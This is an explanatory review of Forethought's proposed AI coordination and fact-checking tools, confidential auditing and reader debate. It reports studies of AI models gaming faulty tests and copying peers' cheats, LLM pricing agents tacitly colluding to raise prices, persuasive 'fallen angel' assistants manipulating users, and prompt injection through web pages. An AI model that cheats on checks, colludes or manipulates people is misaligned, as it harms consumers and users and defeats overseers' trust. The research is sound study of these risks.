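Forethought thinks AI systems can already do basic comparisons of claims with records decently, but that they may raise too many false alarms when checking very large amounts of data. It suggests a right of rebuttal, which would let an institution submit more data to answer an accusation.

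Forethought's design sketches also suggest testing the software on old cases such as Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. A good result would prove little, because the models' training data already includes accounts of the Enron case. It might be better to start by working with a US inspector general, who oversees a government agency and already has legal access to its files. The software could check whether the agency had valid grounds for withholding documents from the public, without the documents leaving the inspector's system. Continuous access to an institution's data would probably require new laws, which the institution may resist.

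### Checking a rival without reading its files

Confidential monitoring could help two AI laboratories that would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Suppose they agree not to train any model above a certain size, but laboratory A won't show laboratory B its training logs. In Forethought's sketch, they jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the question it will answer, such as whether A has exceeded the limit since January.

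The auditor reads A's files and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It keeps a network of hypotheses and evidence, and updates the probabilities as it learns more. For example, it might find that A bought 100,000 chips but that the logs cover only 92,000, and ask where the other 8,000 are. The auditor then writes a report that answers the agreed question and states how confident the auditor is that it had good access and that nobody tried to mislead it. Both laboratories receive the report, and the operator deletes A's data.

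A has to trust that the auditor won't leak A's secrets or keep a copy, and that the report won't reveal more than the agreed answer. B has to trust that the auditor is competent and unbiased, and that A's files are genuine and complete.

The auditor doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the earlier example, each laboratory gets 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race and 4 if it alone cheats. Suppose that when the auditor catches a cheat, both laboratories go back to racing. If the auditor catches cheating with probability d, a cheat can expect 4 − 2d, which is less than 3 once d is above 50%. False accusations raise that threshold. If the auditor wrongly accuses an honest laboratory with probability f, an honest laboratory can expect 3 − f, and d has to exceed (1 + f) ÷ 2. At f = 20%, that is 60%. B may still want a much higher chance of detection, since it gets nothing if A cheats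 and the auditor misses it.

### What secure hardware can prove

Better hardware could reduce how much the laboratories have to trust the auditor's operator. Some chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the computer's owner can't normally look into. Remote attestation lets outsiders check what is running inside. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. B then compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides approved. If anyone has changed even one character of the code, the fingerprints won't match.

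| What the parties want to know | Can attestation prove it? |
|---|---|
| The approved program is running | Yes, if the chip's keys are safe |
| The operator can't read A's data | Mostly, except against physical attacks |
| The program doesn't leak or keep data | Only if experts can inspect the code and rule it out |
| The AI model is unbiased | No, only that it is the agreed model |
| A's files are genuine and complete | No |
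| A has no secret data centre | No |

Parts of this already work. Since 2024, Apple has handled some AI requests on servers that must prove to the user's device that they are running software open to inspection by outside researchers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Forethought's sketch. It describes a prototype that ran standard tests on a Llama model inside a trusted execution environment, so that a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other could both protect their data. But running a fixed list of tests is far easier than investigating a company that may be hiding something.

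In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys and forge attestations. This is a problem if the server is in A's building, because A may have a reason to cheat. Putting the machine somewhere both sides can guard would be safer. Forethought suggests investigating whether it is possible to show exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with both parties.

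A chip cannot verify that the files it is given are real, so Forethought calls for a system that tries to detect when it is in a counterfeit environment. It also imagines robot inspectors that might one day visit offices and interview employees. Its suggested early uses are more modest. A company could prove to investors that it is viable without showing them detailed accounts, or show that its suppliers are ethical without naming them. An auditor could confirm that the documents a party withheld in a lawsuit were all legally privileged.

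### Four votes out of nine

People also need rules for changing a deal later, and a small group may be able to abuse them. Suppose a charity with nine trustees uses charter tech to check its rules. Its chair may call a meeting at a day's notice. Someone proposes that two-thirds of the trustees present may amend the charter, as long as at least five attend. Four trustees could then change the charter at a meeting called the day before.

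The software turns the rules into a graph of who holds which powers and how many votes each decision needs. It compares the graph with a library of known failures, such as a chair who controls the agenda. It finds that if five trustees attend, four of them could rewrite the charter, even though four is fewer than half of all the trustees.

Next it simulates an attack by the chair and three allies. They need at least one of the other five trustees to attend, or the meeting won't count. If three or more attend, four votes are no longer two-thirds. The plot therefore works only if exactly one or two of them turn up. With plenty of notice, each might attend 90% of the time, and the plot would succeed less than 1% of the time. At a day's notice, each might attend half the time. Of the 32 equally likely combinations, 5 have one of them present and 10 have two, so the chance of success is

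(5 + 10) ÷ 32 ≈ 47%.

The first amendment could remove the other five trustees.

Finally, the software explains the problem and proposes a safer rule, such as requiring votes from two-thirds of all nine trustees, or six votes, so the four plotters can't win alone. But if each trustee has only a 50% chance of attending an emergency meeting, even a change that everyone supports will fail about three times out of four. Letting absent trustees vote online would mostly solve this.

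An attack like this happened in April 2022, when someone borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to get a supermajority of votes in a cryptocurrency project called Beanstalk, and passed a proposal that drained its reserves. The project lost about $180 million. Forethought suggests testing charter tech on online communities that change their rules often, so that builders can compare the software's predictions with what happens.

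Some of the software's findings are more reliable than others. The 47% depends on a guess about attendance, but anyone can check the rule and see that four votes may be enough. A scheming chair could also use the report to decide when to call the meeting, which is why Forethought wants access to charter tech to be widespread.

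## Could the tools do more harm than good?

Charter tech could help both a scheming chair and the trustees trying to stop one, and many of the other tools can be used for harm too. Forethought expects speeding up some versions of its coordination tools to do more good than harm. But it calls this an open question and hasn't seen a convincing analysis of which versions are best.

Forethought acknowledges different risks for different tools. Confidential negotiation could help companies fix prices, AI developers collude against everyone else, or a small group plot a coup. Personal assistants could become "fallen angels" that manipulate their users. Forethought also worries that people will trust AI forecasts too much, or use them to plan schemes that benefit only themselves. If forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the rich could buy better forecasts than anyone else and use them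 to get richer.

Forethought also fears that people will become more selfish. Today, a landlord who treats tenants badly gets a bad reputation and may struggle to find new ones. If escrow and cheap arbitration protect every tenant's money, a bad reputation hurts the landlord less, so the landlord has less reason to be decent about anything the lease doesn't cover.

### The promised article on risks

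In December 2025 the authors promised an article on risks, and Forethought published it the following April as *The good, the bad and the ugly*. It deals with how people work out what is true, so it doesn't cover risks such as cartels or coups.

Forethought describes some harms that could occur without anyone intending them. AI can produce plausible errors faster than anyone can check them, and people who rely on it may stop thinking critically. They may also stick with a mediocre tool because it was the first one they trusted. Other harms would be deliberate, such as tailored propaganda, sabotage of honest fact-checking tools, or surveillance used to punish people for what they seem to think.

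The main argument is that improvements or declines in public understanding could reinforce themselves. People need good information to recognise better tools, and models learn from text that earlier models wrote, including its errors. In the past, distorting what a whole society believed took many willing helpers, and people had time to learn to recognise new tricks. AI could do the helpers' work and produce new tricks faster than people learn to recognise them. Forethought therefore thinks it fairly likely that public understanding will become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

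The historical examples, such as the Enlightenment and cults, show that such feedback exists but not how strong it would be with AI. If it is strong, a badly made tool could do lasting harm. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought gives the example of an AI research assistant trained on what people find helpful. Without anyone noticing, it might learn to give explanations that feel satisfying instead of true ones.

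### How persuasive could a fallen angel be?

AI is now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against elite debaters, including four world champions, on British policy questions. On a 100-point scale, the debaters shifted people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

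AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which partners were making things up. This is a particular concern for deep briefing, because a tool that gives its user a lot of information quickly could easily mislead them.

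AI can also change what people do. People donated about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus after a chat with a professional fundraiser than after a neutral chat, and 21 pence more after a chat with an AI. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

AI's effect on people's opinions mostly fades. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues could reach again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But these people had short conversations with a stranger's chatbot, whereas a personal assistant could repeat its message every day.

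*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning beforehand can help. In one of its studies, some participants also learned the particular AI's motives before talking to it. That is hard to arrange for a fallen angel, because the assistant a user would rely on for the warning is the one manipulating them.

### Collusion without a plot

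AI agents can keep prices high without anyone asking them to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but two that were instructed to care about long-term profit still settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. In their written reasoning, they stressed avoiding a price war.

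| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Keppo and colleagues report that Fish and colleagues had earlier found LLM pricing agents colluded however the researchers worded the instructions.

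The row about data matters most for Forethought's tools. Collusion was weaker when one seller couldn't see clearly whether the other was undercutting it. A shared negotiation platform that gave every firm the same view of the market would remove that obstacle to collusion. But collusion nearly vanished with five sellers, and in a test with GPT-5-mini, agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid it. These results come from simulations, and there is little data yet on how such agents set prices in real markets.

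### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Bad conduct can also spread from one agent to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One test of their code was faulty, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

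An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them in the team's records went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

If café owners' delegates could read old negotiations to learn what works, one delegate's successful lie might teach thousands of others to lie. This is speculative, because Vaid tested only programming problems, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat. But it suggests that a platform should hide dishonest examples from other agents instead of just labelling them, while keeping the full record for human auditors.

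### One model behind every deal

The reader who asked about impossibility theorems also worried about what happens if all coordination tools run on the same few models. If a model handles one kind of conflict badly, or slightly favours one side, every negotiation system built on it will do the same by default.

Any rent between $2,600 and $3,000 a month for the café suits both sides, so if a mediator proposes $2,900 instead of $2,700, the landlord gets an extra $200 a month and neither side has reason to complain. Across 100,000 such leases, that would move $240 million a year from tenants to landlords.

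Using several models helps less than one might hope. Say that a model typically tilts rents by $50 a month in one direction or the other. Spreading the leases over ten unrelated models would cut the typical overall tilt to about $16. But if mediators' errors were as correlated as those of the forecasting models in the Polymarket test, at about 0.6, the tilt with ten models would be

$50 × √(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = $40.

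A tilt could also be deliberate. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked who controls the "coordination layer", meaning the systems through which people would make their agreements. The reader compared these systems to financial infrastructure, whose owners can shape the market, and argued that power would concentrate there and not in the underlying models. The claim about the coordination layer seems right, but the claim about the models is doubtful, because a company that supplies the model behind many mediators could tilt them all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about persuasion, that AI suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every user has equal access.

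Forethought's best remedy is open systems that outsiders can audit. An auditor could run thousands of flip tests that swap the landlord and the tenant, and publish the average difference. This would reveal a bias in rents, but a bias in which deals the mediator proposes would be much harder to find.

### Who gets the best tools first?

When Lizka Vaintrob shared the article on which AI changes will come first, a forum reader worried that governments would get the best tools for strategic insight before the public did. An authoritarian government could use them to make its power permanent without misleading anyone, and the public might never learn the tools existed. Vaintrob was also concerned about who gets access and wanted more work on the question.

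A reader of the risks article on Forethought's newsletter expected a split between AI "haves and have nots", with rivals wasting money to outspend each other. A standard economic model shows how much they might waste. If two companies compete for a $100 million contract, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending on AI, each does best by spending $25 million. Together they spend half the contract's value. If the odds depend on the square of spending, so that a small lead counts for more, each spends $50 million, and together they spend as much as the contract is worth.

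### What "defense-favoured" selects for

Forethought doesn't define "defense-favoured" precisely. The April article on risks comes closest, in a footnote about provenance tracing and rhetoric highlighting. Forethought argues there that politicians would respond to these tools with subtler language, but that the public would still gain, because sources are hard to fake and removing crude manipulation is already a big improvement.

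Builders could therefore test a tool by asking whether it would still make potential victims safer if abusers also had it and used it well.

Suppose there are 100 harmful schemes a year and half of them succeed. If a tool doubles the number of schemes, defenders have to stop more than 75% of them for fewer to succeed than before. More generally, if a tool multiplies the number of schemes by k, the share that succeeds has to fall below 1/k of what it was.

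Transparent facilitation passes this test easily. If a few residents want the boiler contract to go to a friend's firm, software that publishes everyone's arguments gives them little help and shows their neighbours who pushed for what. Forethought considers the potential for misuse low here. The test can still fail if the people at risk have no say. For example, homeowners could use the same software to agree openly to keep a homeless shelter out of their street.

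Whether confidential negotiation tools do more harm than good depends on who uses them. Two AI laboratories could use them, along with a confidential auditor, to agree on a slowdown and stick to it, but two airlines could use the same tools to keep fares high. Negotiation software would help the airlines agree on fares, and confidential monitoring would prevent the undercutting that often breaks up cartels.

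Secrecy also makes it safer to look for allies. If a plotter approaches ten army officers and each has a 10% chance of reporting him, his chance of avoiding exposure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A mediator that revealed names only after enough people had agreed would remove much of that danger, both for the plotter and for nurses who want to start a union.

One fix is to keep the bargaining secret but publish the final terms. Most tenants could accept this, and so could the laboratories, which only need to protect their technical secrets, but the airlines couldn't. The nurses would lose some protection, though, because they need secrecy from a more powerful employer. Another fix is a mediator that refuses deals that hurt outsiders, but then whoever writes its rules decides which groups may organise.

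So the criterion is useful for choosing between versions of a tool, but much less useful for deciding whether to build the tool at all, because nobody knows how many new schemes it would encourage or how many of those schemes other people would stop.

### Do the replies hold up?

Forethought's first reply is that the benefits are very large, and that better coordination may be nearly necessary for getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely. The benefits of ordinary deals are easy to believe. The larger claim depends on whether a better chance of a treaty on AI outweighs a higher risk of a coup or a permanent cartel, and nobody has measured how much the tools would change either.

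Forethought also argues that somebody will build the tools anyway, probably with less care. This argument works well for negotiation and matchmaking tools, which companies can sell. It is weaker for confidential monitoring, which could do great harm if misused, because Forethought doubts that commercial incentives alone will be enough to fund it. A philanthropist who funds confidential monitoring may therefore make it available sooner, for use in cartels as well as treaties.

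Broad access is meant to help defenders. One reply under Vaintrob's post argued that sharing a tool widely is enough if people can use the tool to counter its misuse, but that an abuser with far more computing power might still win. Without testing, we can't assume that defenders with less computing power can keep up. Researchers could test this for each tool, for example by having a cheap model look for collusion between expensive ones.

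The same reply pointed out that checking a proposal is often easier than inventing one. That may be true of a charter with a dangerous voting rule, but probably not of persuasion. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, or roughly 2,500 tokens, which would cost 2.5 cents at $10 per million tokens. Checking the conversation's 37 claims at 5,000 tokens each would cost $1.85, over 70 times as much. Defenders can spread that cost over many readers if they are checking a public article, but not if an AI invents new claims for every user in a private chat.

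Finally, the victims of collusion have a strong reason to fight it as a group, but individual victims often don't. If five companies overcharge a million customers by $10 each, every company gains $2 million, while no customer loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have a little.

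Coordination tools could change this. If AI could find the customers and prepare a joint claim for $1 each, suing would be worthwhile even with only a 20% chance of getting the $10 back. But the customers would first have to discover that they were overcharged, which secret deals are meant to prevent. The reply acknowledged that outsiders could block collusion only if they could foresee it and coordinate in turn. To measure how often outsiders succeed, researchers could let some simulated firms collude and give the simulated customers the same tools.

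## How did readers respond, and would people use the tools?

The sketches got a small, mostly friendly response, nearly all of it on the sites where Forethought posted them. Readers argued in most detail about adoption. Some thought the tools would be fairly easy to build but very hard to get people to use, and they were probably right about any tool people would have to install themselves.

### Who commented

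The forum post about the first article, *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut, 2026), got 71 points from readers' votes and nine comments. The comments form a single conversation, mostly about how to get the tools to users. A user called mako yass wrote five of them, and none of the article's authors took part. The post about coordination got 44 points and 16 comments, but nearly half were the authors' replies and one was an automated summary. Only a handful of people commented on each of the posts about personal assistants and strategic awareness.

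There was less discussion on LessWrong. The angels article had 23 points and no comments two months after it appeared there, according to LessWrong's *AI for Epistemics / AI for Human Reasoning*. The strategic-awareness post got two comments, and the coordination post led to the exchange about bargaining theory. One reader of the introductory post thought the project was probably very valuable but lacked a tool to help large groups abandon a bad arrangement together, such as by all leaving a toxic social network at once. One of the authors liked the idea and counted it as coordination tech.

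Two readers left brief, enthusiastic comments under Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics*, the newsletter version of the first article. Others asked on the newsletter about political bias and how to get involved. The series doesn't seem to have prompted much discussion elsewhere.

Some of the people who like these ideas have ties to the project. Across the series, Forethought thanks 23 people for their input, including Lukas Finnveden, whose *Project ideas* made a similar case in 2024, and Ben Goldhaber, who works with Sourbut at the Future of Life Foundation. Their support is valuable, but it isn't an independent verdict on the finished articles. None of the people who commented on the first forum post is on the list, but they are still an unusual audience, because people who read the Effective Altruism Forum are much more likely than most to want their reading fact-checked.

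### How Forethought hopes to find users

Forethought recognizes that many of the tools do the most good when lots of people use them, but that most people won't care enough to look for them. Someone might manage to sell protection from manipulation the way companies sell antivirus software, but Forethought's other strategies don't depend on that.

One way to get people using the tools is to start with "hair-on-fire" users, people with a problem so urgent that they will put up with a clumsy product. Someone who hates how much time they spend on social media might pay for a better feed and patiently rate what it shows them. Those ratings could help train a version for less patient people. Forethought suggests that the first buyers of guardian angels and deep briefings might be organisations in finance, law or health care, where one mistake can be very expensive. For reliability tracking, it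 suggests rating technology pundits for people who spend most of their time online, with a leaderboard so that pundits can boast about a good record.

Another strategy is to build the tools into products people already use, such as browsers, email and Slack. This strategy has the best precedent. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourced context, finds that social media platforms are increasingly adding features modelled on X's notes. The disadvantage is that the platform's owner then controls the tool.

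Builders can also sell to experts, or let other companies' software use the tool directly. A newspaper could run every article through a citation checker before publication, and its readers would benefit without knowing it exists. For forecasting and political analysis, where the first customers are likely to be organisations, Forethought would look for someone inside the organisation to champion the tool, such as a head of planning who has to give the minister bad news.

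How a tool is described matters too. A "guardian angel" tool can sound patronising, so Forethought thinks "catching silly mistakes" may be a better pitch than "enhancing human judgement".

The coordination article is more optimistic about demand because it expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and cheaper arbitration. It expects governments, diplomats and very large groups to be slower to adopt the tools, and recommends that builders start on those cases early because trust takes time to earn.

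These strategies are sensible, but the customers who are easiest to win won't always spread the benefits. An investor will pay for a warning about a dishonest chief executive partly because other investors don't have it. A builder who starts by selling to investors may be under pressure to keep the results from the public, at least until those investors have traded on them.

### Would anyone install it?

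In the first comment under the post by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, mako yass claimed that browser extensions are almost never widely adopted. The commenter argued that people keep proposing tools that put notes on every web page, and sometimes build them, but nobody works out how to distribute them. Browsers leave each user to find and choose extensions alone, so a feature that is useful only when everyone has it never gets started.

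The comment mentions one big exception, that about 30% of internet users block adverts. Surveys asking whether people ever use an ad blocker find roughly the same share, but counts of actual use are lower. Blockthrough, a company that helps websites recover lost advertising income, estimated 912 million users in 2023, or about 17% of the 5.4 billion people online. More than half were on phones, where blocking is usually built into the browser, so probably fewer than one in ten internet users had installed a blocker as an extension.

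This makes the case against extensions stronger than the original comment did. Ad blockers are free, work immediately, and help a user even if nobody else has them. If even they reach so few people as extensions, a tool that mostly tells people things they would rather not hear will probably reach far fewer. But the same figures are encouraging for Forethought's plan to build tools into existing products, since many people have a blocker on their phones only because their browser came with one.

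Earlier attempts to annotate the web also had trouble finding users. Third Voice, launched in 1999, let people attach public notes to any page. Some website owners hated it, it never made enough money, and it closed in 2001. Google, which had far more users to start from, launched a similar tool called Sidewiki in 2009 but shut it down after about two years.

Hypothes.is, the annotation tool mako yass had tried most recently, has lasted much longer. It began in 2011, aiming to let people discuss any page on the web. It is still running, but it is used mostly in education, where teachers assign a text and the class discusses it in the margins. Using it in a class avoids several of the problems that a public tool has. The students all have the software because the teacher told them to use it, they read the same pages in the same week, and they know who wrote each note.

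### Twenty pages instead of the whole web

Henry Stanley was already building a Chrome extension for community notes, but mako yass preferred to create a new, more extensible web, attract people with better blogs and chat apps, and let features such as notes spread from there. Stanley thought this might be trying to "boil the ocean" and saw no need to wait for computing to change so fundamentally. He suggested getting one community to annotate a few pages that its members all read, such as the top 20 posts on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links.

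Some invented numbers show why this is a good idea. Suppose 1,000 people install the extension and each reads 100 pages a day. If their reading is spread at random over a million pages, each page gets 0.1 readers a day on average. The chance that a particular page gets at least five readers on the same day is about

0.1⁵ × e⁻⁰·¹ ÷ 120 ≈ 1 in 13 million.

So five readers would see the same page, out of the million, about once every two weeks, and they would still have to notice a problem, write a note and rate it. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 users reads five pages a day from the same set of 20. Each page then gets 250 readers a day, and if one in ten of them rates a note, it gets 25 ratings. That is enough to be useful, though programmers in one community may agree with each other too much for the ratings to show that a note appeals to people on different sides.

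According to mako yass, people stop reading comments that nobody moderates, while voting systems like Reddit's need more users than an annotation tool will ever attract. Instead, mako yass would prefer to show each user notes mainly from people that user trusts, but building a network of trust is also hard. A newer annotation tool, margin.at, had no moderation system when mako yass looked at it in February 2026, and users couldn't delete their own notes.

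Another of mako yass's suggestions was to let AI write the first notes and make them less prominent as people add their own. This helps with the worst part of starting a network, because the first user already has something to read. The notes needn't cost much if the software covers only a few pages. Checking 20 five-page articles a day, at the earlier price of $1 a page, would cost $100, or ten cents for each of 1,000 users. But X has found that AI can supply notes much faster than people can rate them.

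The extension could also show how many other users have viewed a page. Without this number, a page with no notes might be accurate, or it might just be one that nobody has checked. Suppose 1% of users who see a false claim would write a note about it. After ten users have seen the claim, there is still a 90% chance that it has no note. After 300, the chance is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

So the absence of a note starts to mean something once enough people have looked.

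### Distribution through AI assistants

Another commenter, dschwarz, proposed putting the tools into AI assistants instead of browsers. Anyone can write a plug-in for Claude, and a builder could then try to get Anthropic to list it officially. dschwarz admitted that this would leave most of the distribution problem unsolved, since a listed plug-in is about as easy to ignore as a browser extension.

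The objection from mako yass was about security. Web pages can contain text that manipulates an AI model, so an assistant that reads them all day needs ordinary software around it to limit what it can do. This is a good reason to be careful about letting the assistant act on what it reads. The risk is smaller for a citation checker that can only display a warning, although a dishonest page might still prevent the warning from appearing by manipulating the checker.

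AI assistants work well for tools that people use on purpose, such as deep briefing. They work less well for catching a misleading sentence that the reader has no reason to doubt, unless the assistant is reading the same page. Someone who builds a tool for an assistant also still depends on a large company, Anthropic or OpenAI, just as someone who builds for Chrome depends on Google.

One reader of the angels post thought guardian angels already existed. An AI model wrote all of this reader's emails and was unlikely to write a heated one, so they didn't need protection from sending one. They could also give the model standing instructions to check each draft for other mistakes. The reader added that programmers already have one agent write code while others review it for bugs and security holes.

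That would spare Maria Ortiz the accusation of lying, but it might not prevent the bigger mistake of breaking her company's rule. If she told her assistant to cancel the contract, it might simply do so in a polite email. She would need a second agent that knew the rule and checked the decision as well as the tone. The reader's point is a good argument for building guardian angels as reviewers inside people's AI assistants, and a fairly strong one against the Gmail plug-in that Forethought suggests as a first project.

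Another comment on the angels post warned that a stand-alone app would struggle and that many workplaces don't reward good reasoning, so builders should work with organisations to improve the incentives. A further comment pointed out that accountants' professional bodies already have codes of ethics and helplines for difficult cases. Accountancy looks like a promising niche because accountants have written rules to follow, can get into serious trouble for breaking them, and are already used to asking for advice.

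### What if the other side doesn't use one?

A reader of the coordination post described a problem that could slow the adoption of AI delegates. If delegates always tell the truth and keep their promises, people who bargain in person have an advantage because they can exaggerate or back out. The reader saw three possible outcomes: everybody uses delegates, nobody does, or people corrupt the delegates so that the delegates mislead each other too.

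One of the authors replied that a delegate could still withhold information, and that full honesty might not be the right place to start if it put people off. The author also thought a trustworthy delegate could benefit its user, because it can build a reputation over far more deals than one person makes.

The reader is right about a single bargain between strangers. In the earlier example, an honest seller lost more than half of the usual gain to a buyer who understated what the item was worth. But the seller still gained something, so if the two would not have negotiated without AI, the seller is better off. People may therefore first use delegates for small deals that they don't bother to make now. Someone selling a house already has a human agent, and will want to know that switching to an AI delegate won't lose them money.

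### Would both sides trust the same model?

On Forethought's newsletter, a reader thought the success of some tools would depend on whether people trust the models not to be subtly biased. The person who replied agreed that trust was important, and expected builders to learn as they went and fix problems by changing models or instructions. They also pointed to Forethought's proposed tests for bias and flattery.

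The reply agreed that trust mattered, and said builders would probably learn as they went and fix problems by changing models or instructions. It also cited Forethought's proposed tests for bias and flattery.

A fully open model would help researchers look for bias, but it probably wouldn't win over many partisans, because they won't read trillions of words of training data. It would also have to keep up with the best commercial models, which is expensive. Having users rate AI-written notes, as X does, is cheaper, and a conservative needn't trust the AI that wrote a note if other conservatives have rated it helpful. Ratings don't work for a private briefing or an email warning, which only one person sees, so those tools depend much more on people trusting the model.

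### "The angels need to eat"

On LessWrong, a reader of the strategic-awareness post asked who would do the careful checking that everyone else relies on. The reader argued that most users will be passive, and that even the keenest will check claims only when they have time and think they know the subject unusually well. The reader also asked what these people would get for their work ("The angels need to eat"), and nobody seems to have answered.

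X relies on volunteers to rate notes, so the cost of this work is easy to overlook. The R Street Institute estimates that they spend 7.6 hours on ratings for each AI note that X ends up showing, which would cost $114 at $15 an hour. If 100,000 people see the note and it is worth one cent to each of them, it is worth $1,000 in total, so somebody should pay for it. But no reader has a reason to spend $114 on something worth one cent to them, and each can read the note without contributing.

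A platform could pay for fact-checks out of its advertising income, or a foundation could fund them. Selling a private version of the tool to companies might also fund a public one. In the forum discussion, mako yass doubted that people would build many good recommendation algorithms for Bluesky unless users got into the habit of paying for them. The same is probably true of fact-checks.

AI could reduce the problem by making each check very cheap. Under the strategic-awareness post, the developer of Scry, a database of papers, blogs and forum posts that AI agents can search, described storing AI judgements so that others can reuse them. If a strong model can rate a paper for five cents, rating 500 papers costs $25. A researcher might pay that for their own use and then share the results for free. The developer also wants to let people offer bounties for finding things that meet their criteria.

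This works best for judgements that a model can make from existing text. AI notes on X get much of their evidence from news agencies and professional fact-checkers, and somebody still has to pay those people to ring the police, attend the trial or read the accounts. If readers get the answer from a note instead of visiting the newspaper, the newspaper may lose some of the income that paid for the reporting.

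### Has anyone built the tools?

Stanley's Chrome extension is the clearest example of someone building one of Forethought's designs. He cited the "community notes everywhere" proposal and said he was working on a version of it. He didn't mention any users, and he asked how to find them, which suggests he didn't yet have many.

Other projects resemble the sketches but didn't come from them. The developer of Scry said they had already been building it "in these directions". A reader of the angels post was already working on software to recommend Effective Altruism Forum posts according to how much good they might do. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, by Goldhaber and Sourbut, describes infrastructure that could improve both Wikipedia and AI advisers. But Sourbut co-wrote the sketches and Goldhaber commented on them, so the paper isn't evidence that the ideas have spread to new people.

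The summer 2025 fellowship produced working prototypes, but it took place before Forethought published any of the sketches. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, several of the fellowship's projects are continuing, some with money or other support from the Future of Life Foundation. The foundation hadn't decided whether to run another fellowship. No later fellowship, hackathon or funding call seems to have named the sketches as its basis.

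A forum reader asked why the authors hadn't made simple prototypes, since AI coding tools would have let them learn a lot quickly. One author replied that a quick prototype mainly tests whether current models are good enough with little extra software. Much of the research also dated from six to nine months earlier, when the coding tools were weaker, and the authors weren't sure they were the best people to build prototypes. They preferred to publish the ideas and let someone else develop them.

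That defence is fair on the technical side, because better models would soon have made an early prototype look bad, but it is less convincing about adoption. Testing even a crude email guard with 50 people for a month would have shown how many kept it switched on.
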